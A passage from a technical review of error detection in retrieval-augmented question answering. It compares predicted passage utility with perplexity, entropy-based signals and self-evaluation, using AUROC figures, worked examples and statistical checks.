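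No pair of scores satisfies both losses, and the misleading passage gets the higher score. With a margin of 1 and λ at 0.25, the combined loss for this pair is lowest when the misleading passage scores 0.5 and the helpful one −0.5. Lowering the misleading passage's score or raising the helpful one's by one point would add one point to the ranking loss and take less than a quarter of a point off the weighted cross-entropy. Averaging *a* with *e* removes the conflict, because both losses then favour the helpful passage.

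### Flagging an answer by its best passage

When a user asks a new question, the predictor scores each of the five retrieved passages separately. The score for the answer is the highest of the five:

answer score = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅)

A system flags the answer if this maximum is low. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata call the maximum the QA model's uncertainty, although a high value means the model is likely to be right. Reversing its sign turns it into the kind of risk score that AUROC assumes.

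The table applies the rule to three questions, using the two or three passage scores that the researchers print for each.

| Question | Passage scores | Maximum | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sings with Reba? | 2.77, −0.10 | 2.77 | Not shown for all five passages together |
| How many platforms at Manchester Oxford Road? | −0.42, −0.26, 1.34 | 1.34 | Four through platforms and one bay (right) |
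| Which company did the NAACP target? | −2.64, −2.77, −2.60 | −2.60 | Target Corporation (wrong) |

The Manchester question shows why the rule uses the maximum. The QA model answered "Twelve terminating, two through" when given only one of the low-scoring passages, and "Originally one, later expanded" when given only the other. The remaining passage states that the station has four through platforms and one bay platform. With all the retrieved passages in its prompt, the model used the right information. The average of the three scores is 0.22, so averaging would have made a right answer look doubtful because of passages the model could ignore.

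Cross-entropy trains the predictor to estimate the probability that the QA model will answer correctly from a single passage. The maximum score in the Reba example, 2.77, converts to a probability of 0.94. This may differ from the probability of a correct answer when the QA model reads all five passages. The ranking loss may also have shifted the score, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

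The scores for single passages are reasonably accurate. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested how well the scores distinguish passages that lead the QA model to a wrong answer from those that lead it to a right one. The AUROC averaged 0.77 or 0.78 over six test sets, depending on the QA model. It was highest on PopQA, at 0.88 to 0.91, and lower on WebQuestions, at 0.69 to 0.71. A score based on the probability the QA model assigned to the words of its answer averaged only 0.55 to 0.69.

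### When one passage succeeds and five fail

The maximum rule depends on the assumption that if the QA model can answer correctly from one passage, it will also answer correctly when that passage is one of five. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata checked this on five development sets by comparing the model's single-passage answers with its answer from the full prompt. They used no predictor, so errors in predicted scores could not affect the result.

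| | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from at least one passage, wrong from all five together | 12% | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| The same, if the passage must also support the answer | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Wrong from every single passage, right from all five together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These disagreements, which the researchers consider relatively small, are a small share of all questions but a larger share of wrong answers. A check for errors has to be judged by the share of wrong answers it misses. Gemma2-9B answered about 35% of the development questions incorrectly from the full prompt. If 12% of all questions are ones it got wrong from the full prompt but would have answered correctly from a single passage, they make up about a third of its wrong answers. For the other three models, the share is between 37% and 41%. A predictor that knew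 exactly which single passages lead to right answers would give all of these questions a high score and miss the errors.

Such a predictor would still do well on the remaining questions. For Gemma2-9B, it would catch about 66% of wrong answers and flag fewer than 2% of right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.82. For the other models, the AUROC would be between 0.79 and 0.81. The trained predictors make many mistakes about individual passages but still reach 0.78 to 0.81 on the same development sets, because their scores are graded. A passage from which the model might answer correctly can get a lower score than one that states the answer outright, whereas both count the same in a list of right and wrong outcomes.

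Many of the disagreements seem to occur because the QA model guesses correctly or recalls the answer from training. It has five separate single-passage attempts, of which only one must succeed, but just one attempt with the full prompt. The disagreement rate falls from 12–15% to 4–6% when a single-passage answer counts only if the passage supports it, with *e* at 0.5 or above.

The stricter test also rejects passages that reliably help the model remember. The passage about Alan Menken that prompted the right answer about six Oscar winners would probably fail it. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata report only the looser test's rate for the opposite kind of disagreement, in which the full prompt alone gives a right answer. Under the stricter test, that rate would be at least 1% and probably higher, since more questions would count as having no good passage.

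Some of the remaining cases may arise because the other passages distract the model. Adding a misleading passage to the prompt can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so the answer never looks riskier, even if the new passage makes the model change a right answer to a wrong one. The order of the passages doesn't affect the maximum either, although language models can be sensitive to it.

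Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata accept these limits to keep the method simple. Five passages can form 325 prompts, counting every selection in every order, and scoring each passage separately avoids these combinations. It also gives five training examples per question instead of one. The 1% rate for the opposite disagreement suggests that these questions seldom require the model to combine passages. Multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, are a harder test. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (2025) trains an encoder for such questions on labels that take the preceding passages into account.

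### One score for every answer to a prompt

Tian and colleagues distinguish predictors that use only the question and the retrieved passages from those that also use the finished answer. The utility predictor is of the first kind. During its training, ALBERT and the 72-billion-parameter judge process the QA model's answers, but neither is used to check a new question.

A system can therefore calculate the score as soon as the search is finished. It can run the predictor while the QA model generates the answer, so the check adds little or no delay. Or it can wait for the score before starting the QA model, and search again or decline to answer if the score is low. A check that reads the answer can't avoid the computation needed to generate it.

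The disadvantage is that the score depends on the prompt and not on the answer. A QA model that samples its tokens at random might answer the Reba question with "Linda Davis" on one run and "Patti LaBelle" on the next. The retrieved passages are the same both times, so both answers get a score of 2.77, and no threshold can accept one and flag the other.

This problem doesn't arise in Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's tests, because their QA models always take the most probable token. It would matter more in a product that samples its answers. Changing the instructions could cause a similar problem. The predictor was trained on answers the QA model gave when asked for "a very short phrase". If a developer asked for a paragraph instead, the predictor would give the same scores, even if the QA model then made different mistakes.

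Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest combining the utility score with other features, such as the probability that the QA model assigned to its answer. That probability can differ between the answers "Linda Davis" and "Patti LaBelle", but it is available only after the model has answered.

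## How do repeated sampling and self-evaluation work once passages are in the prompt?

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compare the passage-utility score, which doesn't depend on the QA model's output, with four signals that do: perplexity, sequence entropy, semantic entropy and p(true). Researchers had studied these signals mostly on questions asked without passages. Without passages, a model that has learned little about a subject tends to spread its probability over several answers, which is a sign that its answer may be wrong. But a passage in the prompt can concentrate the probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

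### Perplexity and sequence entropy

Perplexity measures how improbable the QA model found the tokens of its own answer. For an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens, question, passages))

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1/√0.36, or about 1.67. The minimum perplexity is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so a long answer doesn't look risky just because its probability is a product of more numbers. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of only 0.13, but its perplexity is still 1.67.

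Perplexity detects errors only if the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens of wrong answers. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suspect that training a model to follow instructions weakens this link between probability and correctness, and perplexity did especially badly with the two Gemma models they tested.

Sequence entropy uses several sampled answers instead of one:

sequence entropy = −(1/N) Σ log P̃(answer n)

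N is the number of samples, and P̃ is the probability of an answer after the same averaging over tokens. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of one sample's perplexity, so sequence entropy is the average log-perplexity of the samples. The assumption is that a model likely to be wrong spreads its probability over many answers. Sequence entropy and perplexity are closely related, so it is unsurprising that sequence entropy detected errors only slightly better in these tests.

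Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata draw ten samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The answer shown to the user comes from a separate run at temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token. When sampling, the model can pick only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.9 or more is therefore the only one left, and all ten samples will contain it.

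### Semantic entropy

Sequence entropy counts differences in wording as uncertainty. If a model puts half its probability on "Linda Davis" and half on "The singer is Linda Davis", both answers name the same singer, but each looks less probable than it would if the model used only one wording.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to remove this effect, and Farquhar and colleagues published a further study of it in *Nature* in 2024. The method first sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. An entailment model compares the answers, and two belong together if each entails the other. The probability of a group is its share of the total probability of all the samples:

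P(group m) = Σ P(answers in group m) / Σ P(all sampled answers)

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group m) log P(group m)

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group, and log 10, or about 2.30, if they form ten equally probable groups.

Semantic entropy relies on a model's errors varying from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, wrong answers that arise from arbitrary fluctuations in the output. A model that has learned a false fact, or read one in a passage, may give the same wrong answer every time, and semantic entropy will then be low.

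### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this form of self-evaluation, p(true), in 2022:

p(true) = P("True" | question, passages, sampled answers, proposed answer)

A low value signals risk. The method assumes that a model can recognise a wrong answer even after producing it.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata use a version of self-evaluation from Kuhn and colleagues. The prompt lists the model's most probable answer and the ten samples as "brainstormed" answers, so that the model's judgment can reflect any disagreement among them. It then repeats the most probable answer as the one to judge. Twenty examples from the training questions come first, each with the correct choice filled in. Perplexity and the two entropies don't need such examples.

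To use p(true) with retrieval, the researchers added the five passages for the current question to the prompt. The model can therefore compare the answer with the passages, and the researchers describe p(true) as a kind of specialised, powerful entailment model. However, a passage that misled the model when it first answered can mislead it again, because the same passage is in the prompt.

### Two questions that semantic entropy puts in the wrong order

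Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata print the ten samples for several questions, along with an entropy calculated from the number of answers in each group instead of the answers' probabilities. They found that this simpler version usually gives results very close to semantic entropy's.

The model correctly answered the question about the platforms at Manchester Oxford Road station, and all ten samples agreed with that answer, but the method sorted the samples into three groups.

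| Group | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three longer versions, such as "Four through platforms and one terminating bay platform" | 0.3 |
| 2 | Three mostly shorter versions, such as "Four through and one bay" | 0.3 |
| 3 | "Five platforms", four times | 0.4 |

entropy = −(0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 1.09

This is almost the highest value that three groups can have. The first two groups seem to have been separated by mistake, since the sentence "Four through platforms and one terminating bay" appears in both. The rule of entailment in both directions correctly keeps the third group apart, because "Five platforms" does not entail that four of them are through platforms, even though both answers are right. Merging the first two groups would still leave an entropy of 0.67.

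For the NAACP question, which the model answered wrongly, eight of the ten samples repeat "Target Corporation" and one says "Target". The last is a garbled sentence about Target, the National Federation of the Blind and a lawsuit against Michigan. The printed list shows "Target" as a group of its own, which would give an entropy of 0.64, but the stated value of 0.33 matches a split of nine and one:

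entropy = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33

The right answer about the station therefore looks riskier than the wrong one about the NAACP, which an AUROC calculation would count as an error. Predicted passage utility ranks the two answers correctly.

Like the station, the answer to the question about the six Oscar-winning composers is right but has high entropy. Its ten samples form four groups with an entropy of 1.28, although nine of them mention Oscars or Academy Awards. Answers that need a phrase instead of a name seem particularly prone to being split this way.

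### Why a misleading passage produces agreement

The top passage for the NAACP question is about the retailer Target, and the question contains the word "targeted". With that passage in the prompt, sampling at temperature 1 will nearly always select "Target" as the first token. Drawing more samples repeats the error because each one starts from the same passages.

The passage can affect every signal in the comparison. Perplexity is low because the answer's tokens are probable, sequence entropy is low because every sample's tokens are probable, and semantic entropy is low because the samples agree. A p(true) prompt for this question would list "Target Corporation" at least nine times, next to the passage that suggested it.

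Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that sampled answers vary less with retrieved passages than without them. They also found that sampling had no significant advantage over perplexity or self-evaluation, unlike in earlier work on questions without passages.

Passages make many answers right, and those answers should look more certain, so less variation among samples is not a problem in itself. The signals become less useful only if wrong answers also look more certain.

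### Five rules for how uncertainty should change

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five axioms for how an uncertainty measure should change when a developer adds passages to a question. They assume that the passages are accurate and don't contradict one another. Suppose someone asks what Manchester United's stadium is called. If the model answers "Old Trafford" both with and without a passage that confirms it, adding the passage should lower the measured uncertainty. If it answers "Wembley Stadium" both times, despite a passage that names Old Trafford, adding the passage should raise it.

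The table lists the axioms and, for the first four, the percentage of cases in which semantic entropy moved in the required direction on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The figures are for Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, with passages that Contriever retrieved.

| Axiom | Answer once passages are added | What the passages do | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
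| 1 | Stays the same | Support it | Fall | 77 / 50 / 72% |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise | 34 / 36 / 32% |
| 3 | Changes | Support the new answer, contradict the old | Fall | 92 / 85 / 94% |
| 4 | Changes | Contradict the new answer, support the old | Rise | 36 / 55 / 29% |
| 5 | Stays the same | Are unrelated to the question | Stay about the same | – |

Semantic entropy usually fell when it should have fallen, but it also fell in most cases where it should have risen.

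The experiment used about 3,000 questions from each dataset, two models of around seven billion parameters, and ten samples per question at temperature 1. Soudani and colleagues tested three retrieval systems, a document known to be relevant, and a document picked at random. They compared seven measures, though not perplexity or p(true). Four were sequence entropy, semantic entropy, and two variants of these that weight tokens by how much they matter to the meaning. The other three measure how similar the sampled answers are, without using token probabilities.

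Judged by average uncertainty, the measures failed in different places:

- Axioms 1 and 3 held almost everywhere. The main exception was sequence entropy on TriviaQA with Llama2-chat, which rose slightly when retrieved passages supported an unchanged answer.
- No measure met axiom 2 with a statistically significant rise, for either model on any dataset.
- Axiom 4 held only on TriviaQA, mostly for sequence entropy and its weighted variant. The three similarity measures never met it.
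- Axiom 5 had mixed results. With the other model, Mistral-7B, every measure stayed about the same on PopQA, but on TriviaQA all seven changed significantly for both models.

Even a random document could make answers look more certain. One of the similarity measures averaged 4.18 for Mistral-7B on PopQA without a document, and fell to 1.08 with either the relevant document or a random one. But on TriviaQA, sequence entropy rose when the document was random.

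The test of axioms 2 and 4 is less direct than their wording suggests. In the main version, Soudani and colleagues count an answer as contradicted by the passages if it does not match the reference answer. This is valid only if the passages are accurate and contain the correct answer. A real retriever often returns passages that lack the answer or suggest a wrong one, as with Target, and then there is no contradiction to affect the model's uncertainty. A second version uses an entailment model to compare the answer with the passages, and the measures failed axioms 2 and 4 there too. However, that version counts passages as supportive if they neither support nor contradict the answer.

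A measure that breaks an axiom can also still help flag errors. The axioms compare prompts with and without passages, but a working system compares answers that were all generated with passages. If uncertainty fell by the same amount for every answer, the order of the answers and the AUROC would not change. On PopQA with Contriever, the average semantic entropy of Llama2-chat's answers after retrieval was between 3.0 and 3.2 in the two groups of right answers and about 3.4 in the two groups of wrong ones. (These values exceed 2.30 because the study uses a different formula for semantic entropy.) The difference is small but in the right direction, and the AUROC was 0.64 on PopQA, 0.67 on Natural Questions and 0.73 on TriviaQA.

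Soudani and colleagues then used the axioms to correct the measures. They multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends on three scores between 0 and 1:

adjusted uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05 × sameness − 0.05 × old support − 0.90 × new support) × uncertainty

Sameness measures how much the answers with and without passages agree. Old support measures how well the passages back the answer given without them, and new support measures how well they back the answer given with them. If all three scores are 1, the uncertainty falls by 80%, and if all three are 0, it rises by 20%. When MiniCheck, a grounding checker, supplied the two support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.76 on Natural Questions, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on PopQA.

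The researchers take this as evidence that meeting the axioms improves detection, but the gain may come mainly from adding a grounding checker. Compliance with axiom 2 did not improve on Natural Questions or PopQA, and nearly all the weight in the factor is on new support.

### When perplexity works and when it reverses

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) report a more favourable result for perplexity. They tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SQuAD. For each question, the model wrote an ordinary answer from the retrieved passages. They also prompted for a version with one unsupported change, such as a different date, a false link between two facts or an invented detail. A language model judge confirmed that the changed version was unsupported.

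The researchers then matched the two kinds of answer by length so that a detector could not identify altered answers by their length. After matching, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. Perplexity scored 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and dataset, and semantic entropy was weaker on six of them.

In another test, the models answered from only the top passage, and the judge labelled any unsupported claims they made unprompted. In two combinations, the AUROC for perplexity fell well below 0.5, the level of chance, which means that unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers supplied more passages, with the number of unsupported answers out of 100 in brackets.

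| Passages | Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 (71) | 0.200 (93) | – |
| 2 | 0.754 (30) | 0.757 (43) | 0.634 (42) |
| 3 | 0.790 (32) | 0.759 (43) | 0.663 (34) |
| 4 | 0.825 (26) | 0.827 (48) | 0.620 (33) |

The value of 0.200 is based on only seven supported answers, but its entire 95% confidence interval, from 0.07 to 0.40, is below chance. The one-passage results come from a separate set of runs, so the second passage may not explain all of the jump between one passage and two.

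Ansari and Agrahari read the answers and found two common causes. In some answers, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage did not mention. In others, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model supplied a plausible one from memory. Both kinds of answer can consist of highly probable tokens. HotpotQA is especially likely to cause this problem because many of its questions need facts from two articles, and a single passage can supply only one.

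The labels in this study mark unsupported answers, some of which may be correct. If a model correctly remembers a fact that the passage lacks, low perplexity accurately indicates a correct answer, but it counts as a failure to detect an unsupported one. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers could therefore be much higher than the 0.20 for detecting unsupported answers.

The high scores for altered answers are compatible with the failures that Soudani and colleagues found, because the errors have different origins. If someone changes a date in the answer from the one given in a passage, the new date is improbable given the passage, and perplexity rises. When the model itself picks up a false name from a passage or from memory, it generates the name because it assigns that name a high probability. Perplexity detects text to which the model assigns low probability, so it often misses the model's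 own errors.

Even in Ansari and Agrahari's results, inserted errors are easier to detect than errors the model makes itself. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, perplexity reached 0.88 on inserted changes but only 0.62 to 0.66 on unsupported answers that the model produced on its own from two to four passages. It averaged 0.58 on 875 answers from RAGTruth, a collection where people marked the unsupported claims. Other models wrote those answers, which may have made the probabilities less informative. The range of 0.81 to 0.91 is therefore a poor guide to how well perplexity would detect a system's own mistakes.

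### When every sample starts from the same mistake

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree even though they are wrong. One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt. The answer is Seti I, but the retrieval system selected material about Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

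Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. The probability of an answer r to a question q depends on which set of passages c the system retrieves:

P(r | q) = Σ P(r | q, c) × P(c | q)

If the system retrieves nearly the same set each time, one term dominates the sum. Sampling then measures how much the model's answers vary given that set, but not what the model would have answered from better passages. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's comparison meets this condition by design, because all ten samples use the same five passages.

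Lock-in occurs either when the system repeatedly retrieves consistent material about the wrong thing, as with the Osireion, or when it repeatedly finds nothing and the model answers from memory. Julka produced many cases of the second kind by restricting a system to a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), with no ordinary text search as a fallback. On a set of clinical questions, 48 of the system's 66 wrong answers were the same in all five samples, and the system had retrieved nothing in all 48 cases.

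The problem was less extreme in ordinary use but still common. Julka tested GPT-4o-mini on six question sets with five samples per question. The samples showed no disagreement on 59% of 280 wrong answers with passages from text search, and on 42% of 339 with a knowledge graph and text search together. The share varied widely between question sets. With text search, it was 9% on the clinical questions, where there were only 11 errors, and 84% on a biomedical set whose answers are yes, no or maybe, so samples will agree more often by chance.

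These percentages are upper limits on lock-in. A model may repeat an error for reasons unrelated to retrieval, such as a false belief from training or an ambiguous question. Five samples can also miss variation. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will give it in all five samples 59% of the time, but in all twenty only 12% of the time. More samples didn't solve the problem, however. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, 79% of errors with text search showed no disagreement in five samples, and 68% showed none in a test with twenty.

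A score based only on disagreement between samples can't separate unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones, because all unanimous answers get the same score. If 59% of wrong answers are unanimous, then at best the other 41% score above every right answer and the unanimous ones tie with every right answer. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC can't exceed 0.41 + 0.59/2, or about 0.70. Semantic entropy weights groups of answers with the same meaning by probability, but this makes no difference when there is only one group.

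Comparing the answer with the retrieved text can catch some of these errors. In the Osireion case, the passages contradicted "Ramesses II", and an entailment check flagged the answer. In another of Julka's cases, the passages entailed the wrong answer, so that check failed too.

The limit of 0.70 doesn't apply to perplexity or p(true), which can differ between two questions even when all the samples for each question agree, but whether that difference is useful depends on the model. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found p(true) relatively weak on RefuNQ, the test set with questions about things that do not exist, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68. They suggest that a model without the knowledge to answer a question may respond confidently and then fail to judge its response.

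## How well does passage utility pick out wrong answers?

A predictor trained on a QA model's past mistakes could catch errors that the model repeats with confidence. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested this with four open QA models from 2024: Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 400 randomly chosen test questions from each of six question sets, with the top five Wikipedia passages in its prompt. Qwen2-72B compared the answers with reference answers and marked them right or wrong. The table gives each signal's AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the six sets.

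| Signal | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage utility | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| p(true) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Passage utility has the highest average for every model, and it scores at least as high as semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of model and question set. Its average barely changes between QA models. The other signals rely on the QA model's own probabilities, which are far more informative for Llama than for the Gemma models. With Llama, even perplexity reaches 0.73.

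A larger QA model did not make the probabilities more informative. On TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.68 with Gemma2-9B but 0.50, no better than chance, with Gemma2-27B. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that the larger model makes fewer errors and makes them more confidently. The confidence may matter more, because the two models' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point on any of the six sets. Self-evaluation on TriviaQA improved with model size, from 0.75 to 0.83.

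Each utility predictor was trained on thousands of labelled questions, usually from the same set as the test questions, while p(true) used only 20 examples and the other signals used none. Part of the predictor's advantage may therefore come from learning which kinds of question in a set the QA model tends to get wrong. Many PopQA questions, for instance, share a form such as "Who was the director of Champion?" The comparison doesn't include a predictor trained on the question alone, which would show how much the passages contribute.

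### Where the lead comes from

Averaging over the four QA models instead of the six question sets shows that the lead over p(true) comes from three of the sets.

| Question set | Questions | Answered correctly | Passage utility | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 61–65% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | Questions from trivia websites | 77–81% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | Google search suggestions | 63–66% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
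| SQuAD | Written by annotators from a Wikipedia paragraph | 58–61% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | Popular culture facts from the database Wikidata | 49–53% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| RefuNQ | Natural Questions, some with invented names | 35–40% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the two methods are level. On SQuAD, PopQA and RefuNQ, passage utility leads by 0.06 to 0.15.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata attribute this pattern to the quality of the search, finding the two methods comparable when the retrieved passages contain the answer and passage utility better when the search does badly. That fits the results on RefuNQ, where many of the questions can't be answered from the passages, and on PopQA, where the retriever found the answer less often than on TriviaQA. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, because passage utility leads on SQuAD but not on Natural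 Questions or TriviaQA, and all three have about 79,000 training questions.

The averages hide five combinations in which p(true) scored higher:

- TriviaQA with Llama (0.88 against 0.82) and with Gemma2-27B (0.83 against 0.82)
- Natural Questions with Gemma2-27B (0.77 against 0.73) and with Llama (0.79 against 0.77)
- WebQuestions with Llama (0.74 against 0.72)

The methods tied on WebQuestions with Mistral, and passage utility scored higher in the other 18.

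RefuNQ has a large effect on the overall result. Leaving it out reduces the lead over p(true) for every model.

| | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over p(true), six sets | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Lead over p(true), without RefuNQ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

For Llama, passage utility's entire lead over p(true) comes from the unanswerable questions in RefuNQ. If a developer uses Llama and expects only answerable questions, these results give no reason to expect passage utility to catch more wrong answers than p(true), so the case for using it would depend on its cost.

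### What RefuNQ measures

RefuNQ has 2,173 questions taken from Natural Questions, some with names replaced by names of things that don't exist. All of them are for testing, so Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used the predictors they had trained on SQuAD. These reached 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for p(true) and 0.51 to 0.62 for perplexity.

Much of the predictor's score on RefuNQ could come from recognising invented names. Gemma2-9B answered 65% of Natural Questions correctly but only 40% of RefuNQ. If it did equally well on RefuNQ's real questions and was marked wrong on all those with invented names, about 62% of the questions are real. The other 38% would make up nearly two thirds of its wrong answers. A check that flagged all of those questions and no others would have an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with the predictor's 0.79.

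A retrieved passage can hardly match a name that doesn't exist, so the predictor may only need to detect the mismatch. That is easier than telling which of two plausible passages will mislead the model, but it is still useful in a product, where people misremember names and ask about things that never happened.

The marking may also lower the scores of the rival methods. The judge compares each answer with a reference, so it may mark a refusal wrong even when refusing is the best response. Suppose a model replies that it can find nothing called "the Requirtion" and, when tested with p(true), gives a high probability that this reply is true. Both responses are sensible, but they count as a confident error if the judge marks the refusal wrong. The predictor would avoid this problem because its low score for such a question would count as correct whether the model refused or invented an answer.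 How much the marking lowers p(true)'s score depends on how often the models refused and how the judge marked those refusals.

### Which differences are larger than chance

With only 400 questions per set, some of these differences could be accidents of which questions the researchers drew. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with w wrong answers and r right ones:

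SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

If 35% of 400 answers are wrong, there are 140 wrong answers and 260 right ones. An AUROC of 0.79 then has a standard error of 0.025, and one of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.028. Each AUROC for a single model and question set is therefore accurate to within about 0.05 or 0.06.

When two methods are compared, both score the same answers, so a set that happens to be hard lowers both figures. If each figure came from different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.025² + 0.028²), or about 0.04, and a gap of 0.08 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Because the answers are shared, a somewhat smaller gap can be just as unlikely. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata use the paired DeLong test, which takes this into account. In their example, TriviaQA with Gemma2-9B,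 the difference between 0.85 for passage utility and 0.75 for p(true) is significant.

Passage utility scores at least 0.08 higher than p(true) in nine of the 24 combinations. Four of these are on RefuNQ, three are on SQuAD (every model except Llama), and the other two are TriviaQA with Gemma2-9B and PopQA with Mistral. Five combinations favour p(true). The difference of 0.06 on TriviaQA with Llama is borderline, and the other four, between 0.01 and 0.04, are too small to mean much.

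The averages are more precise because chance errors in different question sets partly cancel out. By the same cautious method, the standard error of a difference between two six-set averages is about 0.016. The leads with Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-27B and Mistral are more than three times that, but the 0.02 lead with Llama is not clearly different from zero. Without RefuNQ, the leads with Gemma2-9B and Mistral are still clearly above zero, but the lead with Gemma2-27B is borderline.

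These estimates account only for variation from the choice of questions. Retraining the same predictor would also change its scores slightly. The paper reports two values for Gemma2-27B on PopQA, 0.85 in the main results and 0.87 in a later comparison, so differences of 0.02 deserve little weight.

### Withholding the riskiest answers

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also measured what the scores achieve in selective answering, where the system answers only the questions with the lowest risk. When Gemma2-27B answered the safest 80% of questions according to passage utility, its accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74. (The researchers describe these figures as averages over all six sets, but the model's accuracies average 0.61 with RefuNQ and 0.65 without it.)

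Out of 100 questions, the model would answer 65 correctly and 35 incorrectly. Using passage utility to withhold 20 answers raises accuracy on the other 80 to 0.74, which means about 59 are right and 21 are wrong. The withheld answers are therefore about 14 wrong ones and 6 right ones. Withholding 20 answers at random would leave accuracy at 0.65, while a perfect check would withhold only wrong answers and raise it to 0.81. Passage utility achieves a little over half of that possible improvement, but about 21 of the 35 wrong answers still reach the user.

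Withholding more answers would catch more errors but also discard more right answers. The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises this trade-off by averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers over many cut-offs. Its average across the six sets is 0.74 or 0.75 for passage utility, 0.70 to 0.73 for p(true), and 0.62 to 0.70 for perplexity, depending on the QA model. With Llama, passage utility and p(true) are again almost equal. The methods differ less in AURAC than in AUROC, partly because AURAC also depends on how many questions the model gets right overall. On TriviaQA with Llama, p(true) leads by 0.06 in AUROC but only 0.02 in AURAC.

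### Choosing passages by utility

The passage scores can also be used to choose which passages the QA model receives. The researchers retrieved ten passages for each question and gave Gemma2-9B the best five, the best three or only the best one. They ranked the passages by the retriever's relevance score, by predicted utility, or by the perplexity of Gemma2-9B's answer from each passage alone. Averaged over five question sets, the model answered more questions correctly when the passages were ranked by predicted utility.

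This supports the claim that the scores reflect what helps the model, since a score based only on how hard the question is would be the same for all ten passages and couldn't improve their order. But it is weak evidence that passage utility is the best way to rerank. The test used the same development questions that the researchers had used to choose the predictors' settings, and it didn't include a reranker trained on relevance. Such rerankers can help a good deal. With Llama-3-8B, Tian and colleagues found that reranking the results of BM25, a search method based on matching words, raised the average overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.33 to 0.40.

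### Predicting success before there is an answer

The utility score is available before the QA model writes anything. Other researchers have tested how well such early predictions work and how much they improve once an answer exists.

Tian and colleagues predicted the quality of Llama-3-8B's answers to Natural Questions with a weighted sum of several signals, fitted on 8,757 separate questions. The signals used before generation included relevance measures, the readability of the passages, and how improbable the passages were under the model, given the question. After generation, they added the perplexity of the answer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality for three search methods. E5 is a retriever that compares texts by meaning.

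| Signals | BM25 | BM25 with reranking | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance measures only | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Best combination before generation | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
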